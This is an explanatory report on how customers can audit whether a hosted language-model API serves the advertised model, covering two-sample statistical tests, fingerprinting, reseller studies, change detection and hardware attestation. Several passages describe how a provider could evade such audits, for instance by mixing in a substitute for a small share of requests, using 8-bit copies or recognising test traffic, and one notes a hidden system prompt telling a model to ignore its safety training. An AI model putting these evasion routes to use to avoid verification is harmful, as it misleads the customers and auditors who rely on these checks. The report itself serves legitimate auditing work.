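If *r* and *r*′ are two answers from the reference, and *a* and *a*′ two from the endpoint, then

MMD = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*r*, *a*)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. If the models are identical, answers from different sides are on average as similar as answers from the same side, and the MMD is zero.

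Suppose the reference and the endpoint each answer "Is storm damage covered?" four times. The reference gives "Yes it is" three times and "It is covered" once, while the endpoint gives "Yes it is" once and "It is covered" three times. Identical pairs score 3 and the others score 0. Within each group, half the pairs are identical, so the average score is 1.5. Between the groups, 6 of the 16 pairs are identical, so the average is 1.125. The estimated MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.125 = 0.75.

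A permutation test shows whether 0.75 is large. It pools the eight answers and recalculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. The MMD is 0.75 or more in 34 of these splits, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, which is no evidence of a difference. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

This kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words combine. If one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, and another splits its answers evenly between "red van" and "blue car", the MMD between them is zero. Some other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they may need many more answers. One counts only exact matches, and a small sample of long answers may not contain any.

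### How well the test works

To measure the test's power, Gao, Liang and Guestrin had five open-weight models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. They compared the original models with versions they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern identifying it as machine-written). With an average of ten continuations per snippet, the median power was 77.4%.

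Customers will often get worse results, because that experiment compared tokens and many APIs return only text. When the researchers compared characters instead, the test still detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, as well as replacements from other model families. It detected a watermarked copy 32% of the time and an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

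"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 on 31 endpoints from nine providers, serving four Llama models. It counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and eleven endpoints met that criterion. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together.

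Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers also seemed less varied. The paper prints three continuations of a book reference from each source. All three from Perplexity named the same publisher and the year 1988, while the three from Meta's weights all differed.

Each audit cost less than a dollar. The findings are now too old for an insurer to use in choosing a provider. Together passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass doesn't prove that an endpoint runs at full precision.

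### Ranking each answer among the reference's own

The rank-based uniformity test asks the endpoint each question only once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe the method, which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has four steps:

1. Send 100 prompts to the endpoint, once each, and have a local copy of the model answer every prompt 100 times.
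2. Score each answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy. The most likely next token has rank 1, the second most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

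For example, an answer whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27. If 60 of the local answers score lower and 10 score the same, the answer gets a random position between 0.60 and 0.70.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often will have positions bunched near 1, and one that is too predictable will have them bunched near 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With *n* positions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

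*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, the 5% cut-off for the test statistic is between 0.4 and 0.5. Evenly spread positions, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, give a statistic of about 0.02, which is below the cut-off. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, which is above it.

With only one call per prompt, the customer can use 100 ordinary questions instead of repeating ten questions ten times each. The test traffic then looks more like normal use, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise.

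Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 calls each. They varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that almost always caught the substitute would score close to 1.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
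| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gain in detecting 4-bit copies ranged from negligible to large, and neither test detected 8-bit copies well. Both were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training, with the rank-based test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 and MMD between 0.75 and 0.82.

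The rank-based test is also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. On a Mistral 7B endpoint run by Hugging Face, MMD detected a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD detected a difference in 21% of trials.

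Running the same model on a different type of GPU caused few false alarms. The rank-based test rejected the model in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, somewhat above the intended 5%.

The main computing burden of the rank-based test is generating 10,000 answers for each audit on a local copy of the model that reveals its token probabilities. This burden is small for a 3-billion-parameter model but not for a very large one.

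### Subtle substitutions and ordinary noise

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well such checks work against a provider that is trying to save money undetected. Substituting an 8-bit copy of the model was enough to evade most text-based checks. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of four models were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing original from 8-bit answers, the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is didn't work either, because models often named their family or maker but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision.

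Benchmark scores were also a poor guide. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. Some differences were larger, such as a fall from 20.4% to 15.2% for Llama 3 8B on mathematics. But a customer would struggle to tell most of these changes from chance after a single run.

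A provider can also hide a substitute by using it for only some requests. In Cai and colleagues' tests on larger Llama models, MMD's power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. Mixing works so well because the MMD is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of the answers. When that share is a fifth, the MMD is only 4% of what it would be for the substitute alone, so the customer would need roughly 25 times as many answers to get an equally clear signal.

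A hosted model can give different outputs from a local copy of the same model even when the temperature is set to zero. When Cai and colleagues compared API services with local copies of two models on 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. They put this down to numerical variation in GPU calculations and differences between providers' software.

Even token probabilities, which reveal more than text, shifted slightly between versions of the serving software and between two types of GPU, so the customer has to decide how large a shift is suspicious. The customer also needs a provider that returns these probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none, while OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

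An earlier version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* called token probabilities the strongest software method. The abstract of a later version concludes that ordinary variation on production systems defeats this method, and calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". That seems right for detecting 8-bit copies and part-time substitution, but it is too strong for a provider that replaces Llama with an unrelated model on every request. The MMD test caught that kind of substitution every time in simulations.

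### Asking the same short question many times

Many customers can't run a large open-weight model themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, needs at least 16 GPUs in the company's recommended set-up. Ventor-QTest, which Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent published in August 2026, removes the need to run the model by using its maker's own API as the reference. That API has to return token probabilities, but the endpoint under test only has to return text.

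The test has 12 short prompts, each asking the model to choose among two to four digits. The reference gives its probabilities for each prompt in a single call. The endpoint answers each prompt 50 times, one token at a time, and the test counts how often it picks each digit. Anything else goes into an "other" category. The test then estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the endpoint's distribution *θ* and the reference's distribution *π*:

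*D* = Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ ln(*θ*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

Suppose the reference gives two digits a probability of 0.5 each, and the endpoint picks the first in 35 of 50 calls. A simple estimate of the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. Even a perfect copy would average about 0.01, because 50 random choices rarely split exactly in half. Ventor-QTest smooths the counts slightly and subtracts the average divergence of 20,000 simulated samples from a perfect copy. It then averages the result over the 12 prompts.

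Wu, Ying and colleagues tested seven routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash, including DeepSeek's official API as a control. They also ran each route on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out on the command line.

| Route | Estimated divergence | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official control) | −0.001 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 37.1% |
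| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 50.6% |

The official API passed and all six third-party routes failed, with p-values of 0.00035 after correction for testing seven routes. At official prices, the 600 calls to each route cost about a third of a cent.

The differences are probably real, but the control is easy to pass because it compares DeepSeek's API with itself. It doesn't show whether the same weights would pass on another company's hardware and software. The saved records omit some settings, including top-p, which removes the least likely tokens before the software picks one. If a provider's defaults differed from DeepSeek's, the digit counts could change even with the same weights. The p-values also assume that repeated calls are independent, but caching or routing could make that false.

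A larger divergence didn't mean worse results on harder tasks. All seven routes scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA Diamond, with no clear relation to the divergence. Each score is uncertain by about 6 percentage points, so this comparison could have missed a small effect. On Terminal-Bench, two of the rejected routes did better than the official API.

The second part of Ventor-QTest looks for occasional large deviations. Each route generates 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and the test measures how unlikely each token is under the reference's probabilities, compared with the average those probabilities predict. DigitalOcean had the most extreme runs. It also passed 82.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks that needed the fewest model requests, but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. Wu, Ying and colleagues suggest that long tasks give rare deviations more chances to cause a failure.

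This result is exploratory, and DigitalOcean's route may simply have been slow, since 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts. The researchers ran the benchmark at a different time from the output test and collected DigitalOcean's results separately. Pass rates also fell on the other routes as tasks got longer, from 76.5% to 28.2%.

### Checking whether the model works

A customer may care less about small differences in probabilities than about whether the model can do its job. The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot AI released alongside Kimi K2.6, tests this by comparing a provider's results with those of Moonshot's official API.

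Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks. The first confirms that the provider enforces the required settings, and the others begin only if it passes. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a version of this check for an open evaluation tool, fails a provider that accepts the wrong temperature. Two more checks test how the service handles images. Another uses competition mathematics, because long answers can expose memory bugs and quantisation damage that short ones don't. The last two test tool calls and programming, though Moonshot hasn't published the programming check.

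The official API for K2.6 scored 98.4% on the mathematics check, 91.0% on reading text in images and 78.8% on the other image check. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI promised a public leaderboard of providers' results. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the company followed K2.6 with Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October.

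Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the predecessor of this tool, did publish results by provider, most recently from 15 November 2025. It sent 4,000 requests to each provider and measured two things. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The trigger score measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. It combines precision (the share of the provider's tool calls that the official API also made) and recall (the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made):

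*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Moonshot ran Kimi K2 Thinking repeatedly on the official API, the average score was only 76% because the model's choices are partly random, so Moonshot accepts any score above 73%. Eleven of 13 other deployments of the model met this standard. Chutes scored 68.1% and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for the official API.

Schema accuracy varied more, from 83% to 100%. Together met the trigger standard, but about 15% of its tool calls were invalid. That error rate would matter to customers whose software depends on tool calls, regardless of which weights Together was running.

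### What a failed test establishes

A failed test shows that the hosted model's outputs differed from the reference on the prompts tested, at that time and with the settings used, but not what caused the difference, whether anyone intended it, or whether it does any harm.

Faults in serving software can lead an outsider to suspect that a genuine model is fake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran Kimi K2's published weights on vLLM, the open-source serving program. The first run of Moonshot's verifier produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with more than 1,200 from the official API. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of Kimi's reply, so the model often just continued the user's text. The software also garbled some earlier messages and discarded tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly wrong format.

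After the developer and Moonshot's engineers fixed the main problems, 1,007 of the model's 1,325 tool calls were valid. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own API prevents these with a component that limits which tools the model can name, but vLLM had no equivalent.

The result of the comparison can depend on the reference. Published weights running on a customer's own server can behave differently from the maker's official API, even though both are authentic, so a provider's outputs could match one but not the other.

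Not every difference makes the answers worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. An insurer whose provider fails a test should first check the settings, then ask the provider for an explanation and run its own past claims questions through both endpoints. Running those questions is the best way to tell whether the difference matters for the insurer's work.

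### When the weights are secret

Outside customers have no trusted reference for most closed-weight models. A customer who buys Claude Fable 5 through a cloud company could compare its outputs with those from Anthropic's own API, but that would test only the reseller. If the customer suspects Anthropic itself, they have nothing independent to compare the outputs with.

Fewer tests are also usable. The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, and Ventor-QTest needs token probabilities from the reference. The MMD test needs only text from both sides, so it could still compare a reseller with Anthropic. But if the two services ran different safety filters, the test might reject a reseller that was serving the right weights.

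## Recognising a model and noticing silent changes

A customer may want to know which model an endpoint is running, whether it is the one the provider named, or whether it has changed since last week. To identify an unknown model, the customer needs a library of outputs from many known ones. To check the provider's claim, one trusted reference is enough, as in a two-sample test. To detect a change, the customer needs only earlier outputs from the same endpoint. This comparison works even for closed-weight models with no independent reference, but it can't show that the endpoint was running the right model to begin with.

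### Matching answers to known models

Asking a model its own name gives weak evidence, because a model can reliably give its name only if its training or system prompt supplied it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and SOLAR 10.7B identified itself as GPT-3. They think this usually happens because developers train models on text from other models, mostly OpenAI's. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. An operator can also put any name in the system prompt.

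The tool LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, which the researchers picked from about 50 candidates. A useful question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt and temperature. Requests that a model should refuse are useful, for example, because the wording of a refusal varies between models but depends little on the system prompt.

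An embedding model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses all eight pairs to pick the most likely model. The researchers trained this network on 75 simulated applications for each of 42 model versions, with varied system prompts and sampling settings. In tests on simulated applications with settings not used in training, it identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. Its worst result, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with a fine-tuned copy. Another version of the tool can add new models to its library without retraining, and it recognised models left out of its training 81.2% of the time.

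LLMmap does much worse on recent models in realistic settings. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested it on 12 newer models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long and taken from real applications. It identified the model correctly 36.6% of the time when it chose among 27 candidates using a library built from a single general prompt. With only 12 candidates and a library built from the other prompts, its accuracy was 57.4%. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on tracing modified models back to their parents, and its first guess was right in 5 of 22 cases.

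Filters can block fixed questions used to identify a model. A jailbreak filter blocked four of LLMmap's eight questions, and a filter for off-topic requests rejected almost all of them. Li and colleagues instead ask a question that suits the service, such as one about claims for an insurer's assistant. They give each candidate model the first half of the service's answer and compare its continuation with the real second half. The service and the candidates also answer a follow-up question. This method identified the right model 80.6% of the time among 27 candidates and 87.0% among 12.

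### Fingerprints from "random" choices

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 37, 42 or 57.

The full test has ten tasks of this kind, such as flipping a coin or naming a random animal, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each of the 40 combinations gives a distribution of one-word answers. To compare an endpoint's distribution *P* with the reference's distribution *Q*, the test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

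JSD = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model outputs "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, the result is about 0.15. The distance between two models is the average result over the combinations.

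In July 2026, Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44 in total. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, while halves from different models were typically 0.463 apart. A customer can therefore accept a provider's claim if the distance from the reference is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the test's error rate at the threshold where it accepts substitutes as often as it rejects genuine models.

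| Task and language combinations | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 queries costs a few cents at most. But if substitution is rare, an error rate of 7.3% can still make most of the alarms false. For example, if an organisation checks 100 endpoints and five of them run substitutes, the full test would catch four or five of the substitutes and also reject about seven of the 95 genuine endpoints.

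These error rates come from comparing answers that Bruckner collected in the same run, which is easier than comparing answers from two providers. Bruckner could also test the harder case, because OpenRouter reached 31 of the models through more than one provider. One measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random pair from the same model is closer together than a random pair from different models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from another provider.

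Ten of the 34 pairs of providers serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. A typical pair of different models is much further apart than the 5% cut-off. The ten pairs deserve a closer look, but updated weights or disclosed quantisation could explain the differences.

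The test also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, unexpectedly resembles the open-weight Qwen3 235B. The distance between them was only 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The method can be wrong about ancestry, since it placed an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

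Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because the test depends on the model's immediate choice. Some flagship chat models were also unusable because they used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a single visible word, which suggests hidden reasoning. Bruckner hasn't measured how far fingerprints drift over several months, or whether rewording the questions changes them.

### A study of unofficial resellers

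The most worrying results come from services that resell closed-weight models without documenting how they access the maker's service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers shadow APIs. They often sell to customers in countries where the maker does not offer access.

To find shadow APIs, the researchers started with papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had published their code. They identified 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of them, and four have since closed.

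The researchers chose three of the 17 for closer testing because they were popular, accessible and offered enough of the relevant models. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap with an updated library and compared the results with those from the official APIs.

Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, meaning their fingerprints matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more (12.5%) matched the right model, but their distance from its stored fingerprint was more than 1.25 times the official API's.

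The failures were not all of the kind that would save a reseller money:

- Four endpoints matched a small open-weight model from another maker. One sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5 7B, for example.
- Two sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model.
- Five matched a close relative of the advertised model. An endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o.

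Some of the matches are probably wrong. LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Qwen2.5 7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4 9B, solved 3.3% of those problems. LLMmap returns the nearest model in its library, and both endpoints were unusually far from their match. They may well have been running something other than GPT-5, but GLM-4 9B seems very unlikely.

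The researchers tested their method on six endpoints they ran themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, LLMmap would be expected to flag fewer than one of 24 endpoints by mistake, so chance alone can't explain the eleven it flagged. But the rate could be higher on real resellers, because an unknown system prompt can also change the fingerprint.

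A second method supports the general finding. Zhang and colleagues applied the MMD test to each reseller's answers on several benchmarks and found a statistically significant difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons.

All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the correct model's fingerprint, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% for Google's own API. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices didn't predict better accuracy.

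These figures come from services selected for undocumented routes and resold credentials. The researchers excluded documented services such as Azure and OpenRouter, and they do not extend the results even to the other 14 services. The figures therefore don't mean that an insurer buying Claude through Amazon has a 46% chance of getting another model. A company that buys cheap access from an anonymous reseller has much more reason to worry about getting a different model.

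### Marks prepared before deployment

All the fingerprints described so far rely on patterns that a model happens to have. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this similarity matching from verification with a secret key. With a key, an auditor can look for a pattern deliberately added to the model's output, but only if the provider cooperates before the service goes live.

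SUMMARK, a system that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, puts the pattern in reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show alongside an answer. It works in three steps:

1. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary.
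2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those tokens more often. The provider runs the add-on without being able to read the key or the token sets.
3. Later, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's set in a summary and compares the count with a threshold.

For example, a 200-token summary from the claimed model might contain 90 tokens from the set, while one from another model might contain 60. The auditor needs only the summary, the claimed model's name and the key. Marking the summary leaves the answer almost unchanged, and the models' mathematics scores hardly changed.

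With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The main tests used only four open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a model like Claude Fable 5.

Detection of 8-bit copies was mostly good but varied by model. For the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was between 4% and 45%. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection of substitutions on mathematics to 79% on average. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

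Even a reliable result would apply only to the summary. If separate systems write the summary and the answer, a correct mark in the summary doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

### Detecting a change over time

Once an organisation has tested a model, it mainly needs to know when the model changes. Repeating a full set of tests every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to detect changes with much less testing.

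Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.52 and another's from −1.20 to −1.60. Then *S* is (0.02 + 0.40)/2, or 0.21. A permutation test shows whether 0.21 is more than the usual fluctuation.

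One prompt is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. In tests on altered copies of five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its average AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. One request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test on the same schedule.

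Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. They set a high threshold, so they probably missed smaller changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

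None of the suspected changes were at OpenAI, although the researchers watched 19 of its endpoints. In a later study, OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` values changed constantly, which suggests that many of those changes had little effect on the model's outputs.

The method works on closed-weight models if the API returns log-probabilities, as xAI's and some of OpenAI's did. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

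Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without log-probabilities. They use border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the model's first choice. A model gives each token a score before it calculates probabilities. If two tokens are ahead of all others and the first leads the second by Δ, its probability at temperature *T* is about

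1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*T*))

When two tokens are tied, the difference between their logits, Δ, is zero and each appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model moves Δ to 0.01. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises only to 50.2%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If the prompt had one clearly more likely token instead of a tie, the model would give that same token at this low temperature before and after the change.

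Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between runs make them fairly common in practice. The method has a search stage and a monitoring stage:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Ask up to five of these border inputs 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers.
3. Later, ask each one three times and compare the results with the record.

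Three samples from a two-way tie will all be the same a quarter of the time, so a single border input is weak evidence. The probability that five independent border inputs each give three identical answers by chance is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

This method reached an AUC of 0.9 in the researchers' tests, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test cost $67 to do about as well. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they selected cheap endpoints, so the share could differ for expensive flagship models. The method also requires access to the first token the model produces, which two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid along with the model's reasoning.

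Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, on 29 January.

Both methods, like other output tests, can't show what caused a change, but an alarm is a good reason to run a more expensive test.

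### How many requests to check

A provider that can recognise test traffic can defeat any finite set of probes. Even if it can't, a small share of substituted requests is easy to miss. Suppose a provider sends a random 1% of requests to a cheaper model, and the customer's test catches every probe that reaches it. The probability that 300 random probes all miss the substitute is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. To reduce this to 1%, the customer would need 459 probes. In general, if a share *s* of requests goes to the substitute, it takes roughly 3/*s* probes to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once.

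Real tests can't recognise the substitute in every answer it gives. If it answered 1% of requests and the test recognised it only half the time, 300 probes would miss it about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). Fingerprints do much worse because, as with the MMD test, a substitute is hard to detect when its answers are mixed with the expected model's. In a 240-query audit with Bruckner's method, only two or three answers would come from the substitute.

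## Trusted hardware that reports which weights it loaded

Output tests can easily miss a substitute that answers only a few requests. Trusted hardware can supply evidence for every answer instead. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The provider starts the model server in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures the software it starts with.
2. The GPU that will run the model supplies its own signed report.
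3. The server's software checks the weights against an expected hash as it loads them.
4. The server creates a key, and the processor includes that key in the signed evidence.
5. The customer's software sends a fresh challenge and checks all the evidence before it sends a prompt.
6. The answer comes back over the protected connection, or with a signature.

A provider can skip some of these steps and still truthfully advertise attestation, so it matters what each one adds.

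### Measuring the server and the GPU

A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read and change everything in them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the memory of a confidential virtual machine with keys the hypervisor never has.

When the machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Without this measurement, the insurer would know that the machine was private but not what it was running. The program could be forwarding every prompt to a cheaper model elsewhere.

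The GPU needs its own evidence because it does nearly all of the model's calculations. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each NVIDIA GPU contains a secret fused into the chip. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its report, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked. It then looks up NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.

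NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many such servers, combines the GPU's evidence with the processor's in one report. If the GPU's evidence is missing, the virtual machine may be passing weights and prompts to an ordinary GPU, where the server's operator could read or change them.

### Attested code with the wrong weights

Weights usually load from disk after the machine has started, so the launch measurement doesn't include them. Suppose a provider sells access to Llama 3.3 70B and attests that its server runs a genuine copy of vLLM. The server loads whatever model is in a folder called `llama-3.3-70b`. If the provider puts the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in that folder, the launch measurement stays the same and every signature still verifies. The customer can confirm that the server runs vLLM but can't tell from the attestation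 that the wrong model is answering.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in TEEs, addresses this with a tool called Modelwrap. The launch measurement covers both the expected hash of the weights and the code that enforces it. It works as follows:

1. Modelwrap divides the model's files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block.
2. It hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. For a 140-gigabyte model, about 34 million hashes become 267,000, then 2,100, then 17, then one.
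3. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the command line that starts the operating system, which the launch measurement covers.
4. Whenever the server reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root. If they don't match, the read fails.

The measurement therefore commits the server to particular weights before it loads any of them. The root hash also fixes the weights' numerical precision. Anyone can check the root hash of a public model by downloading the same version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and running Modelwrap on it. For private weights, customers can confirm only that the root hash stays the same.

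In Tinfoil's worst-case tests, these checks made loading about 80% slower. They add no delay once the weights are in GPU memory, because the server no longer reads them from disk.

A simpler approach is to hash the weights once when the server starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this and refers to the same hash in the evidence for every answer. If the program hashes a file and then opens it again to load it, an operator who controls the disk could swap the file in between. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids this by keeping the checked bytes in protected memory and loading the model from there.

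Neither method checks the weights again after loading, so someone still has to inspect the measured software for ways to change them, such as a command that loads another model.

### Tying the evidence to a connection and an answer

A provider could run one attested server that loads the advertised weights and a hundred ordinary servers. It could then show the attested server's genuine evidence to customers whose prompts go to the ordinary ones.

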